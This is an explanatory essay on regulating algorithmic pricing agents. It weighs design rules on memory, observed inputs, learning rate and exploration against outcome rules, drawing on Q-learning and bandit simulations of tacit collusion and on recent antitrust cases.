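# Regulating how AI agents are built versus regulating what they do

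## Two targets for a rule: how an agent is built and what it does

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal, with little or no human direction at each step. When agents with different owners operate in the same market, their interactions can cause harm that no owner ordered. Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing. Two competing sellers each let a program set the price of a product, and each program's only goal is its own seller's profit. After a while, both programs charge well above the competitive level, though nobody at either firm made a deal or told the software not to undercut the rival.

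A government that objects to this result can restrict how the agents are built, for instance by forbidding them to use rivals' prices as inputs. Or it can leave the design to the firms and act on the prices the agents charge. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from competition policy, the branch of law and economics that deals with cartels and monopolies, although interacting agents also carry other risks.

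Pricing software is well established. Nazzini and Henderson's *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (2024) cites a 2016 analysis of 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon that identified 500 sellers with automated pricing. The paper separates rule-based software, which follows instructions that a person wrote (undercut the cheapest rival by a fixed amount, but never go below a set minimum), from software that adjusts its own behaviour to raise long-run profit. Learning software is harder to regulate because it can arrive at a pricing strategy that no person wrote. Even simple learning software can do this. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) notes that the learning algorithms sellers use are often much simpler than the deep learning behind modern AI.

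### A market with two sellers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product. Each unit costs a seller 5. In every round each seller picks a price of 10 or 8 without knowing what the other will pick. One seller's results look like this:

| | Rival charges 10 | Rival charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 10** | sells 10, earns 50 | sells 2, earns 10 |
| **Seller charges 8** | sells 20, earns 60 | sells 10, earns 30 |

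A seller does better charging 8 whether the rival charges 10 (earning 60 instead of 50) or 8 (earning 30 instead of 10). So in a single round both charge 8, and neither gains by changing its price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The price at that equilibrium is the competitive price, and any higher price is supra-competitive. Both sellers would prefer to charge 10, since each would earn 50 instead of 30. Buyers would prefer 8, since they get 20 units either way and would pay 160 instead of 200.

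Undercutting can stop being profitable when sellers set prices repeatedly. Suppose each seller charges 10 if both prices were the same last round and 8 if they differed. If both start at 10, a seller that undercuts the other earns 60 that round. The prices now differ, so both sellers charge 8 in the next round and earn 30 each. The prices then match again, so both return to 10. The undercutter has made 90 over those two rounds, but would have made 100 by staying at 10. Undercutting therefore pays only if a seller values next round's money less than half as much as this round's. Two sellers that each pursue their own profit can thus keep the price at 10 indefinitely without ever communicating.

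Economists call the round at 8 a punishment, whether or not anyone intended it as one. Tacit collusion is pricing above competitive levels that sellers sustain without an agreement or any communication. Economists use "collusion" for both secret cartels and silent coordination, while many lawyers keep the word for the illegal cartel (Gal 2023, *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*).

### Why tacit collusion is generally lawful

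If the owners of the two firms meet and agree to charge 10, they break the law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If each seller instead arrives at 10 by watching the other, there is no agreement and generally no violation. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), a case about below-cost cigarette prices, the U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a way for a few firms to in effect share monopoly power, and called it "not in itself unlawful". A judge would also struggle to word an order against it, since every sensible seller takes account of its rivals. The Court thought tacit collusion was hard to achieve because firms have only ambiguous signals to go by, and an attempt to discipline a rival is likely to set off real competition. Gal argues that tacit collusion was tolerated partly because it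 was believed to be rare, and that pricing algorithms undermine this belief because they detect price changes sooner, respond to them faster and misread them less often.

An agreement to fix prices is illegal even when software carries it out. Gal cites the 2015 American prosecution of a seller named Topkins, who with his co-conspirators designed and shared pricing algorithms to carry out their illegal agreement. Cases are harder when rivals use the same supplier's software. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit by guests who allege that Atlantic City casino-hotels fixed room prices through a common software provider. The Ninth Circuit, the only appeals court to have considered the issue before then, had upheld the dismissal of such a claim, according to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026). Another law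 firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees a consensus forming among judges that a claim can go forward if the rivals allegedly fed confidential data into a common pool from which the software drew its recommendations, and fails otherwise.

The law of agreements concerns what passed between the owners, so it does not reach two sellers who train separate agents on separate data and communicate nothing to each other. Nazzini and Henderson record some debate over whether American or European law might already cover this situation. Gal says it does not, and most writing on the subject starts from the same premise. A government that wants to prevent the price of 10 therefore has to regulate either how the agents are built or what they do.

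### Design rules, outcome rules and the strategy between them

A design rule restricts how an agent is built or configured, whatever the agent then does. It acts on design parameters, the settings that a developer or deployer chooses. Four of them come up constantly in the research on pricing:

- observation, the information an agent receives before it acts, such as rivals' prices or only its own sales;
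- memory, the past information on which it can condition its next action;
- the learning rate, the weight it gives to its newest experience when it updates its estimates;
- exploration, its trying of actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn what they yield.

"No pricing agent may store a rival's past prices" is a design rule. A seller that breaks it is liable even if it always charges 8.

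An outcome rule attaches consequences to an agent's observed behaviour or to the harm it causes, however the agent is built. For example, a rule might penalise a seller whose agent holds its price above the competitive level for a year. A seller charging 8 would not pay the penalty, whatever its software stores in memory.

An agent's settings shape the strategy it learns in training, and that strategy, a mapping from situations to actions, determines its prices. In the two-seller market, an agent that remembers one round can face four situations: both sellers charged 10, both charged 8, it undercut its rival, or its rival undercut it. A strategy assigns one of the two prices to each situation, so there are sixteen possible strategies. The developer doesn't choose the strategy, and the sales record doesn't reveal it. Two agents that always charge 10 leave the same record as two agents that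 charge 10 but would answer an undercut with 8, until someone cuts a price. A rival could exploit the agents that always charge 10, whereas the threat of retaliation makes undercutting the others unprofitable.

Gal makes the same distinction but calls the two kinds of rule "process-based" and "harm-based" prohibitions. Proposals of both kinds have been around for years. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists several: Ezrachi and Stucke wanted technical restrictions on the data that algorithms use, Hartline and colleagues devised a statistical test of the algorithms' output, and Harrington favoured examining the code as well as testing its output.

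The choice is much older than pricing software. Writers on environmental and safety regulation had long divided rules into technology-based ones, which mandate particular equipment or procedures, and performance-based ones, which require a result and leave the means open. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) added a third type, which requires a firm to plan. In their scheme, management-based regulation applies at the planning stage of a firm's activity, technology-based regulation at the acting stage, and performance-based regulation at the output stage. American food-safety rules are one of their examples of management-based regulation. A meat processor must identify the points in its production where contamination can occur, set its own limits for each, monitor them and correct any breach. Government inspectors may review the plan and the records.

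A design rule is close to a technology-based standard. An outcome rule is somewhat broader than a performance standard because it also includes liability after harm has happened. A management-based rule for pricing might require a seller to write down how its agent could come to sustain high prices, choose warning signs, keep logs, and intervene when the signs appear. It would leave the agent's settings and prices to the seller. Coglianese and Lazer found this approach effective where firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble monitoring the result. Pricing fits that description fairly well, because anyone can see a price but an outsider may not know the costs and demand that determine the competitive price.

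Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI and favor management-based rules. They say AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed design standards or uniform performance tests. They give the example of a design rule that bans the use of race as a variable, under which a model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race. A ban on observing rivals' prices has the same problem, since an agent can infer something about those prices from its own sales. Their objection to performance tests is weaker for pricing agents. They accept such tests for AI with a narrow, well-defined task, such as a car's braking system, and setting a product's price is about as narrow as AI tasks get.

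### The experiment that started the debate

Economists were writing about the possibility of algorithmic collusion by about 2015. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the heated discussion of it to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Calvano and colleagues let simple learning agents set prices against each other in a simulated market, then examined both the strategies the agents had learned and the prices they charged.

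The agents used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each agent keeps a table. A row stands for a situation, in this case the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period, and a column stands for a price the agent could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the agent revises the one cell it has just used:

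new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, and δ, the discount factor, is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. In period t, the agent explores with probability e^(−βt) by picking a price at random. Otherwise, it charges the price with the highest estimate in its current row. It explores constantly at first and less often over time, and exploration fades sooner when β is larger.

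In the main version, two sellers with equal costs offered similar but not identical products. Each could choose from fifteen prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. That gave each agent 225 situations and a table of 3,375 cells. The agents knew nothing about demand and could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

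To measure the result they used an index, the average profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. In the two-seller example, competitive profit is 30 and monopoly profit is 50, so a seller that averages 47 per round has a profit gain of 17/20, or 85%.

Calvano and colleagues obtained the same figure in the experiment they analysed most closely. Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β, the gain lay between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, still far above the competitive level. With more exploration, the gain with three sellers rose to nearly 75%.

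High profits alone do not prove collusion in the economist's sense, because badly trained agents can overcharge by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore computed each agent's best possible reply to the strategy its rival had learned. In the experiment they analysed closely, both agents were playing a best reply in about half of the sessions, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2% of its attainable payoff. The agents had little to gain by changing strategy, so their high prices were not mistakes.

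A second test showed why. Once the agents had settled down, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, then let both carry on as they had learned. The rival responded by cutting its own price. Where both agents had settled at 1.78 (on a unit cost of 1), the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the retaliation made the forced cut unprofitable. After a small cut, both agents went even lower before recovering. This is how the one-round punishment in the two-seller example would look if it faded out gradually, whereas a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not drop further first.

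Removing the conditions for punishment eliminated most of the effect. Agents with no memory cannot respond to an undercut, and they priced close to the competitive level. Short-sighted agents did too. At a δ of 0.35 the profit gain was 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for up to about 12%. Below that value of δ the gain rose slightly, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of lowering δ, which also gives new information more weight in the agent's updating. Rule-makers might note that changing one setting can alter how another works.

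Calvano and colleagues presented these results as a proof of concept, and the speed of learning is its weakest point. At the middle of their grid, the agents took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at five minutes per period, though prices started to rise long before that. Firms could train their agents in simulation first, but such training carries over only in part. When trained agents were paired with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The simulated conditions were also favorable, with a fixed set of sellers who all ran the same type of algorithm. When an additional seller entered and left at random, the gain dropped below 60%.

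*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) disputes that such collusion is autonomous at all. It treats the choice of settings as a game between the people who design the algorithms, and argues that high prices emerge only when the designers coordinate their settings, which would itself be explicit collusion. Calvano and colleagues did set α and β themselves, and they remarked that it would be interesting to let firms choose them strategically. If the objection holds in real markets, the gap in the law is narrower than it looks, although a plaintiff would still have to show that the designers had coordinated.

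The most important fact for choosing between the two kinds of rule is that nobody programmed the retaliation. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) stresses that the scheme of reward and punishment was never an input to the algorithm, and its recommendations include statistical tests on data from deployed agents. Calvano and colleagues had already suggested that agencies and courts demand a suspect's pricing algorithm and run it in a simulation of its industry, which they could never do with a human manager. But how an algorithm is built clearly matters too. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, reports that some families of learning algorithm provably reach the equilibrium of the one-round game while others tend towards higher prices, so a regulator might want firms to use the competitive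 families. In the original experiment, changing a single design parameter to give the algorithms one period of memory moved them from near-competitive prices to a profit gain of 85%.

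## Limits on what an agent may see and remember

If one period of memory is enough to move learning agents from near-competitive prices to most of the monopoly profit, a regulator might simply forbid the memory. It might also hide rivals' prices, which would leave the agents little worth remembering. Both rules assume that the threat of punishment is what keeps prices high. That threat works only if sellers can detect an undercut and respond quickly, as Clark and Ershov explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The argument for the limits runs as follows:

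1. Without punishment, each seller gains by undercutting, so high prices collapse.
2. A seller can punish an undercut only if it detects it, so it needs to see its rival's price.
3. Punishment comes after the undercut, so the seller also needs to remember what it saw.
4. An agent that lacks either the information or the memory therefore cannot punish, and prices fall to the competitive level.

In the two-seller market, suppose each seller charges 10 until somebody charges 8, and from then on charges 8 forever. This is a harsher threat than a single round of punishment. With a discount factor of δ, a seller that stays at 10 expects

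50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts earns 60 once and 30 in every later round:

60 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 60 + 30δ / (1 − δ)

Staying at 10 is at least as good when 50 ≥ 60(1 − δ) + 30δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. The one-round punishment needed a δ of at least 1/2, so the threat of permanent low prices also restrains sellers that care less about the future.

Without memory, a seller cannot tell whether anyone has ever undercut, so it must behave the same way after every history and can't carry out the threat. Undercutting earns an extra 10 this round and costs nothing later, so both sellers charge 8, however patient they are.

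The same arithmetic applies to a rule that delays information instead of removing it. If a seller discovers an undercut only after k rounds, the undercutter earns 60 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. At a δ of 0.9, the threat still deters undercutting with a delay of ten rounds but not eleven. Rounds can be very short, though, and then δ is close to 1. In principle, a price war that began eleven years after the undercut would still deter a seller that discounts money by 10% a year. No real seller plans that far ahead, but delay alone still seems a weak remedy.

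### What a seller's own sales reveal

A ban on observing rivals' prices would change nothing in the two-seller market, because a seller can work out its rival's price exactly from its own sales. A seller that charges 10 sells 10 units if its rival also charges 10, and 2 units if the rival charges 8. It can therefore carry out the same threat without ever receiving the rival's price as an input, by charging 10 until a round in which it sells only 2 units, then charging 8 forever.

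This inference is reliable only because demand never varies. Suppose that in one round out of ten, bad weather cuts a seller's sales at a price of 10 from 10 units to 2, although its rival has not changed its price. A seller that follows the rule will soon start a permanent price war by mistake. If it becomes more forgiving, its rival can undercut it and have the lost sales mistaken for the effect of bad weather. The ban therefore makes punishment harder where demand is erratic but does little where demand is steady. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms*, also note that a seller's demand still reflects its rivals' prices when its algorithm ignores them. They warn that withholding competitors' prices from algorithms may not have the desired effect, and suggest that regulators watch markets with predictable demand most closely.

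### High prices without punishment

The experiments behind that warning challenge the first step of the argument, because their agents reached high prices without punishing anyone. These agents used bandit algorithms, which record the average profit from each price they have tried and use those averages to choose the next price, without any representation of a rival.

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) had two bandit agents play a repeated game with the same structure as the two-seller market. Each agent had access only to its own past choices and profits. Douglas and colleagues traced the outcome to what they call synchronicity, meaning how often the rival chose the same price when an agent chose a given price.

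Their condition is easy to work out for the two sellers. Let h be the share of a seller's rounds at 10 in which the rival also charged 10, and l the share of its rounds at 8 in which the rival also charged 8. Its average profit from charging 10 is 10 + 40h, and from charging 8 it is 60 − 30l. The seller therefore rates 10 above 8 when

40h + 30l > 50

If the two sellers choose independently, h and l add up to 1, so the left side can't exceed 40 and a price of 8 looks better. If they always match, the left side is 70 and a price of 10 looks better. The price of 10 starts to look better once they match in about 71% of rounds at each price.

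Two agents that run identical algorithms with no randomness, and start with no data, try the same price in every round. When they try 10 they each earn 50, and when they try 8 they each earn 30. Neither ever tries 8 against a rival at 10, so neither records the 60 it would earn. Each agent therefore rates 10 as the better price, based on its own records.

Douglas and colleagues proved that two identical deterministic bandits always end up this way. Agents that keep choosing at random with a fixed probability never do in the long run, and agents whose randomness fades sometimes do. It can also happen without identical software. Of 73,000 simulated games between agents with different exploration settings, 41.3% ended with both agents preferring the high price. When one agent started between 1 and 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 games did. These percentages are averages over randomly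 drawn payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in real markets. They do show that high prices can persist despite a ban on using rivals' prices or a penalty for algorithms that punish undercutting, as Douglas and colleagues point out.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) had found the same effect in a more detailed market. Two sellers with no costs chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. Both sellers used an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which picks the price with the highest average profit plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The researchers added random noise to the profits and varied its size. They ran 500 simulated markets at each noise level for 2 million periods and analyzed the last 1,000 periods.

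| Signal relative to noise | Median price | Markets where the two prices were within a cent | Share of attainable profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (very noisy) | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 10 (very clear) | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

When profits were noisy, chance led the two sellers to try different prices, and prices stayed near the competitive level. When profits were clear, the sellers came to try the same prices at the same time. A seller that raised its price then lost few customers, because its rival had raised its price too. As a result, the algorithm underestimated how many customers a higher price would normally drive away.

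The last column of the table shows how these high prices differ from those Calvano and colleagues found. Their agents gave up only 0.2% of what they could have earned against their rivals' strategies. In the clearest market here, sellers gave up 19% of what they could have earned against their rivals' actual prices. The high price was a mistake, and a seller that could see its rival's price would have a good chance of noticing that undercutting was more profitable. In such a market, a ban on observing rivals' prices could help keep prices high.

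Evidence from outside the simulations is suggestive at best. Hansen and colleagues re-analysed prices for 830 products on Amazon and found that the top two sellers' prices tended to be either almost uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. That pattern fits the simulations, but the researchers could not see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and they don't claim to have shown that this mechanism was responsible.

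### When sellers change prices at different times

In all of these experiments, both sellers set their prices in the same rounds once both had entered, even when one started late. Real shops change prices when stock runs low or traffic jumps, which may not happen to two competitors at once.

The simulations in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, published in August 2026, varied this timing. Two Q-learning agents changed their prices at random moments. Whenever one did so, the other changed its price at the same instant with probability q. At a q of 1 they always moved together, and at 0 their timing was independent. The agents came in three versions, which differed in the information they could use to choose a price:

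| What the agent's price could depend on | Always moving together (q = 1) | Independent timing (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | high prices if exploration is low | about competitive |
| Rival's average price since the agent's own last change | high prices, with punishment | little better than random play, almost no punishment |
| Rival's current price | high prices, with punishment | still high prices, with punishment |

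The agents in the top row could reach high prices only by moving at the same time. While both charge a low price, their estimates of its value fall until both switch to the high price. If they move at different times, the first to raise its price earns little because its rival is still charging the low price, so it lowers its price again. In one run, the researchers had two such agents move together for 100,000 updates. When they then made the agents' timing independent, the high prices disappeared and did not return.

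This partly restores the case for hiding rivals' prices. When timing is independent, agents that know nothing about their rivals' prices compete, while agents that see the current price still collude. The study therefore recommends that regulators forbid algorithms from using rivals' prices, or restrict the information they receive, for instance by regulating the automated collection of prices from competitors' websites. A platform that controls the data could publish averages over time instead of current prices. From an average, an agent can learn that its rival was cheap at some point but not what it charges now, which makes an undercut harder to identify and answer.

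How far this applies depends on how independently agents time their moves. Bidders in a repeated auction all move at once, and although online sellers mostly don't, a surge in demand can lead several of them to change prices simultaneously. The versions that used rivals' prices were also tested in only ten runs at each setting of q. The contrast between the average and the current price is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one simulated market with two sellers, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

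### Old prices and value estimates

A limit on memory looks stronger than a limit on observation, since it would also prevent a seller from acting on its own past sales. Calvano and colleagues' memoryless agents priced close to the competitive level, but other researchers have found high prices with memoryless agents. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) reconciles the two findings, concluding that such high prices can last an extremely long time before they inevitably collapse.

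In this research, "memoryless" means only that the agent's choice can't depend on past prices, so its table has a single row. That row still holds an estimate of the value of each price. The estimates reflect everything the agent has earned so far, which makes them a compressed record of the past. A rule against storing old prices wouldn't affect these estimates, and banning them as well would forbid this kind of learning altogether.

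The two-seller market shows how the estimates can hold a price up. Take a δ of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose both agents have been charging 10 for a long time and value it at 100, which is what 50 per round is worth at that discount factor. Suppose too that each values 8 at 80, because it has tried 8 only when its rival was doing the same. (Each attempt earned 30, and the updating formula adds half of the best estimate, 100.)

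Now one agent experiments with 8 while its rival stays at 10. It earns 60, and the formula moves its estimate for 8 from 80 to 83:

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (60 + 0.5 × 100) = 83

That is still below 100, so the agent goes back to a price of 10. The rival earned only 10 in that round, so its estimate for a price of 10 falls from 100 to 96. That is still well above its estimate of 80 for the low price, so it doesn't move either. The agent has returned to the high price even though the rival didn't punish the undercut. If the rival stays at 10, the agent needs eleven such experiments before it rates 8 above 10. Experiments become rare once exploration has faded, so this could take a very long time.

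Even then the low price may not last. The estimate of 80 was too high, because if both sellers charge 8 forever, the income is worth only 60. Once the rival also charges 8, the agent's estimate for 8 starts to fall. Its estimate for 10 stays where it was when the agent last charged that price, so 10 soon looks better again, and both agents may return to it.

Xu and Zhao studied this process in a class of games that includes the two-seller market. They proved that if the agents never stop exploring, however low the rate, they spend almost all their time at the competitive price in the long run. Each round of undercutting and recovery removes some of the excess from the agents' estimates. But exploration also adds some back, because trying a poor price raises that price's estimate whenever the agent's best estimate is high. The process therefore resembles a random walk that ends only when it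 reaches the competitive price.

In simulations with 100 possible prices, the time this took rose faster than exponentially with the discount factor. Some memoryless agents did this quickly. Those that experimented only with their best available reply needed a single experiment in auctions where the winner pays the loser's bid, but more than 10,000 in auctions where the winner pays its own bid.

The long-run theorem is of little practical use to buyers, because a high price that lasts for millions of rounds is effectively permanent for them. Calvano and colleagues found near-competitive prices in the settings they used, but a regulator can't assume that the result holds for memoryless agents in general. A memory limit would reliably prevent only strategies that respond to past prices. Preventing those strategies is still useful because they make undercutting unprofitable. Without them, a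 seller with better software could profitably undercut the memoryless agents at any time.

### Proposals to bar rivals' prices as an input

Data limits already apply to RealPage, an American supplier of rent-setting software. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have argued for going further, for reasons unrelated to collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), they observed that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. They showed in a model that simple algorithms of this kind can raise prices even when every seller competes.

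In a 2021 letter to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown explain the mechanism using the example of a large retailer that can copy any price cut almost at once. Slower rivals learn that cutting prices won't win them customers, so they stop doing it. The letter draws on data from five large American online retailers, which changed prices at intervals ranging from weekly to within the hour. The faster retailers charged less than the slower ones, which makes their algorithms look competitive even though they may be raising prices across the market.

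In the two-seller market, suppose one seller's software always matches the other's price before any customer arrives. The other seller now chooses between earning 50 if both charge 10 and earning 30 if both charge 8, so it charges 10. This works in a single round, without any memory. A rule that only stopped agents from storing rivals' past prices would not prevent it, but a rule against using rivals' prices at all would. A seller might still notice a rival's price cut from its own sales, but only after losing some customers.

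According to Douglas and colleagues, Brown and MacKay mainly recommend prohibiting algorithms that base prices on competitors' prices. The letter more tentatively suggests either limiting how firms process rivals' prices or making all firms change prices at the same intervals, such as once a day. It calls for more research because both options have drawbacks. For example, limiting the use of rivals' prices could make it harder for sellers to judge demand.

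Making everyone change prices together would remove the fast retailer's advantage, but it would also create the synchronised timing that helped learning agents reach high prices in the 2026 simulations. Western Australia has required petrol stations to change prices together once a day since 2001, under a scheme called FuelWatch meant to help drivers compare prices. According to the 2026 study, the scheme's effect is disputed, but most academic research points to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also made petrol prices more transparent but let stations choose their own timing, and competition increased. The two countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, but it is still a reason to prefer limiting inputs over imposing a common timetable.

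Ballou proposes using rivals' prices as evidence of a violation rather than banning them as an input. The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to FTC Antitrust Regulation* (2021) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission would challenge tacit collusion as an "unfair method of competition", a category that doesn't require an agreement. The agency would act only where nothing except the competitor could have influenced the pricing decision. Critics objected that firms could easily lie about why they raised their prices. That objection is weaker when software sets the price, because an investigator can check which inputs the agent received.

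### Information that competition needs

Some proposals would go beyond limits on single inputs and require algorithms to be independent of each other. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (July 2026) argues that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would rule out the algorithms that find competitive prices. It criticizes laws in California and New York and a US Senate bill on this ground.

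The argument uses two benchmarks for an agent's earnings. The first is calibrated regret, the average gain an agent would have made by systematically replacing each price it chose with another, for instance by charging 8 every time it charged 10. An agent with no calibrated regret has made full use of what can be learned about the situation from its own choices. The second benchmark is what the agent would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. If it earned more than that, the pattern of its price changes must have reflected something useful about its rival's behaviour. In this technical sense, the agents have exchanged valuable information, even if each responded only to its own profits.

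The paper proves that an agent with no calibrated regret cannot always avoid this. Its simplified example has three options and an environment that changes halfway through:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Over 100 rounds, the agent must choose option 1 throughout the first half, which earns it 25, because the environment might never change and it would then regret any other choice. In the second half, it can stay with option 1 for at most 25 more rounds. If it stayed longer, its total from option 1 would be negative, and it would regret not having chosen option 3 in every round in which it chose option 1. It must spend the remaining rounds on option 2, since option 3 pays less. It finishes with at least 25, whereas no single option would have earned more than 0. The full proof replaces the changing environment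 with a rival that learns gradually, and shows that for any such rival there are games in which the same thing happens.

These games are worst cases, as the paper acknowledges, and ordinary pricing may look quite different. The theorem counts against rules that require agents' behaviour to carry no information about one another, but not against a narrow rule that bars rivals' prices as an input, because the agents in the proof never see their rival's actions. The paper instead proposes that regulators separate the information agents need to optimise from the information that predictably helps them coordinate.

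An agent can use a rival's current price to undercut it or to retaliate against an undercut. The agents in the proof learn after each round what every option would have earned, including the ones they did not choose. A seller that sees only its own sales has to experiment to find this out. Xu and Zhao found that memoryless agents always reached the competitive price, even without exploration, when they updated the estimate for every price after each round using what it would have earned against the rival's actual choice. In the two-seller market, an agent that knows its rival charged 10, and knows how customers respond, can work out that 8 would have earned 60. This leads an agent without memory to undercut, but one that remembers past prices can use the same information to recognise an undercut and retaliate.

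## Limits on learning rates and exploration

A memory limit does not affect an agent's value estimates, which can keep a price high on their own. A regulator could instead restrict how the agent forms those estimates, by limiting its learning rate or setting how much it must explore. An inspector could check both settings in the agent's configuration, but the regulator would first have to know which settings to allow.

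In Q-learning, the learning rate α sets how far each new result moves the agent's old estimate. At an α of 0 the agent never learns, and at 1 it forgets everything but its latest experience. If a seller looks only at current profit, δ is 0 and the updating formula shrinks to

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × profit just earned

Suppose such a seller values a price of 10 at 50 and a price of 8 at 30, which are the profits when both sellers in the two-seller market charge the same. Its rival then drops to 8 for good, so a price of 10 now earns only 10. After n rounds, the seller's estimate for 10 is 10 + 40 × (1 − α)ⁿ:

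| Rounds at 10 since the rival's cut | Estimate at α = 0.1 | Estimate at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 46 | 30 |
| 2 | 42.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 31.3 | |
| 7 | 29.1 | |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the seller keeps charging 10 for seven rounds before its estimate for that price falls below 30. With a rate of 0.5, this takes two rounds, because the estimates for the two prices are equal after the first.

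Slow learning makes undercutting more attractive, just as a delay in detecting the undercut would, because the rival earns 60 instead of 50 until the seller reacts. A reaction after k rounds deters the rival only if δᵏ ≥ 1/3, where δ is the rival's discount factor. That means δ must be at least about 0.85 against the slow learner but only 0.58 against the fast one. On this reasoning, a regulator should want agents to learn slowly.

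The conclusion reverses if the price cut is accidental. If the rival charges 8 once and then returns to 10, a seller with an α of 0.1 lowers its estimate to 46 and keeps charging 10. With an α of 0.6, the seller lowers its estimate to 26, switches to 8, earns 60, and stays there. Slow learning therefore keeps high prices stable after accidental cuts, while fast learning discourages deliberate undercutting, so neither a cap nor a floor on α addresses both effects.

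### The range of settings in the original experiment

Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate, α, from 0.025 to 0.25, and the speed at which exploration fades, β, from 0 to 0.00002. They left out higher learning rates because an agent that explores a lot would forget too quickly what it had learned. The agents punished price cuts at every combination tested. Their profit gain tended to be largest when α and β were both low, so that agents explored extensively and retained what they learned, but lowering either too far reduced the gain. A regulator choosing among these values could have moved the gain within a range of 70% to 90%, but not down to the competitive level.

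Banning random exploration would have made collusion worse. In one variation, Calvano and colleagues switched it off and gave every price a very high starting estimate. Each price an agent tried then earned less than estimated, so the agent moved on to another, exploring without any randomness. These agents learned to collude almost perfectly. A rule on exploration would therefore also have to cover the starting estimates.

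The discount factor, δ, complicates a limit on α in a similar way. Calvano and colleagues note that the effective weight of new information is roughly α(1 − δ). At an α of 0.15, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35 raises this weight thirteenfold, from 0.0075 to 0.0975. A firm could therefore comply with a cap on α and still speed up its agent's learning by lowering δ, though the agent would then also care less about future profits.

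### How much exploration is enough

A seller that stops exploring too early can keep its price high by mistake. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel report in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), suggest insufficient exploration as one cause of outcomes that merely look collusive. The seller in the worked case would make this mistake if it had charged 8 only when its rival did too, and stopped exploring before undercutting often enough to correct its estimate of 30.

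Requiring more exploration would correct that mistake, but it would also give agents more opportunity to learn punishment. Den Boer and colleagues studied how agents learn punishment in a market with only two prices, using agents that remember one round. Three of the sixteen possible strategies can each form an equilibrium when both sellers use it and exploration is low enough. One always charges the low price. The other two are the threats from the two-seller market, which respond to an undercut with either a single round of low prices or low prices forever.

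The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of five speeds and counted how many ended with both agents using the same one of the two punishing strategies:

| β (higher means exploration fades faster) | Runs ending in a punishing equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 1% |

Cutting exploration short almost eliminated these collusive equilibria, but prices were not necessarily competitive. At a β of 0.0001, about 53% of runs settled on pairs of strategies that were not equilibria, and den Boer and colleagues found that a substantial share of high prices were not supported by a punishing equilibrium. A regulator that ended exploration early could replace collusion with the errors that Abada and Lambin describe.

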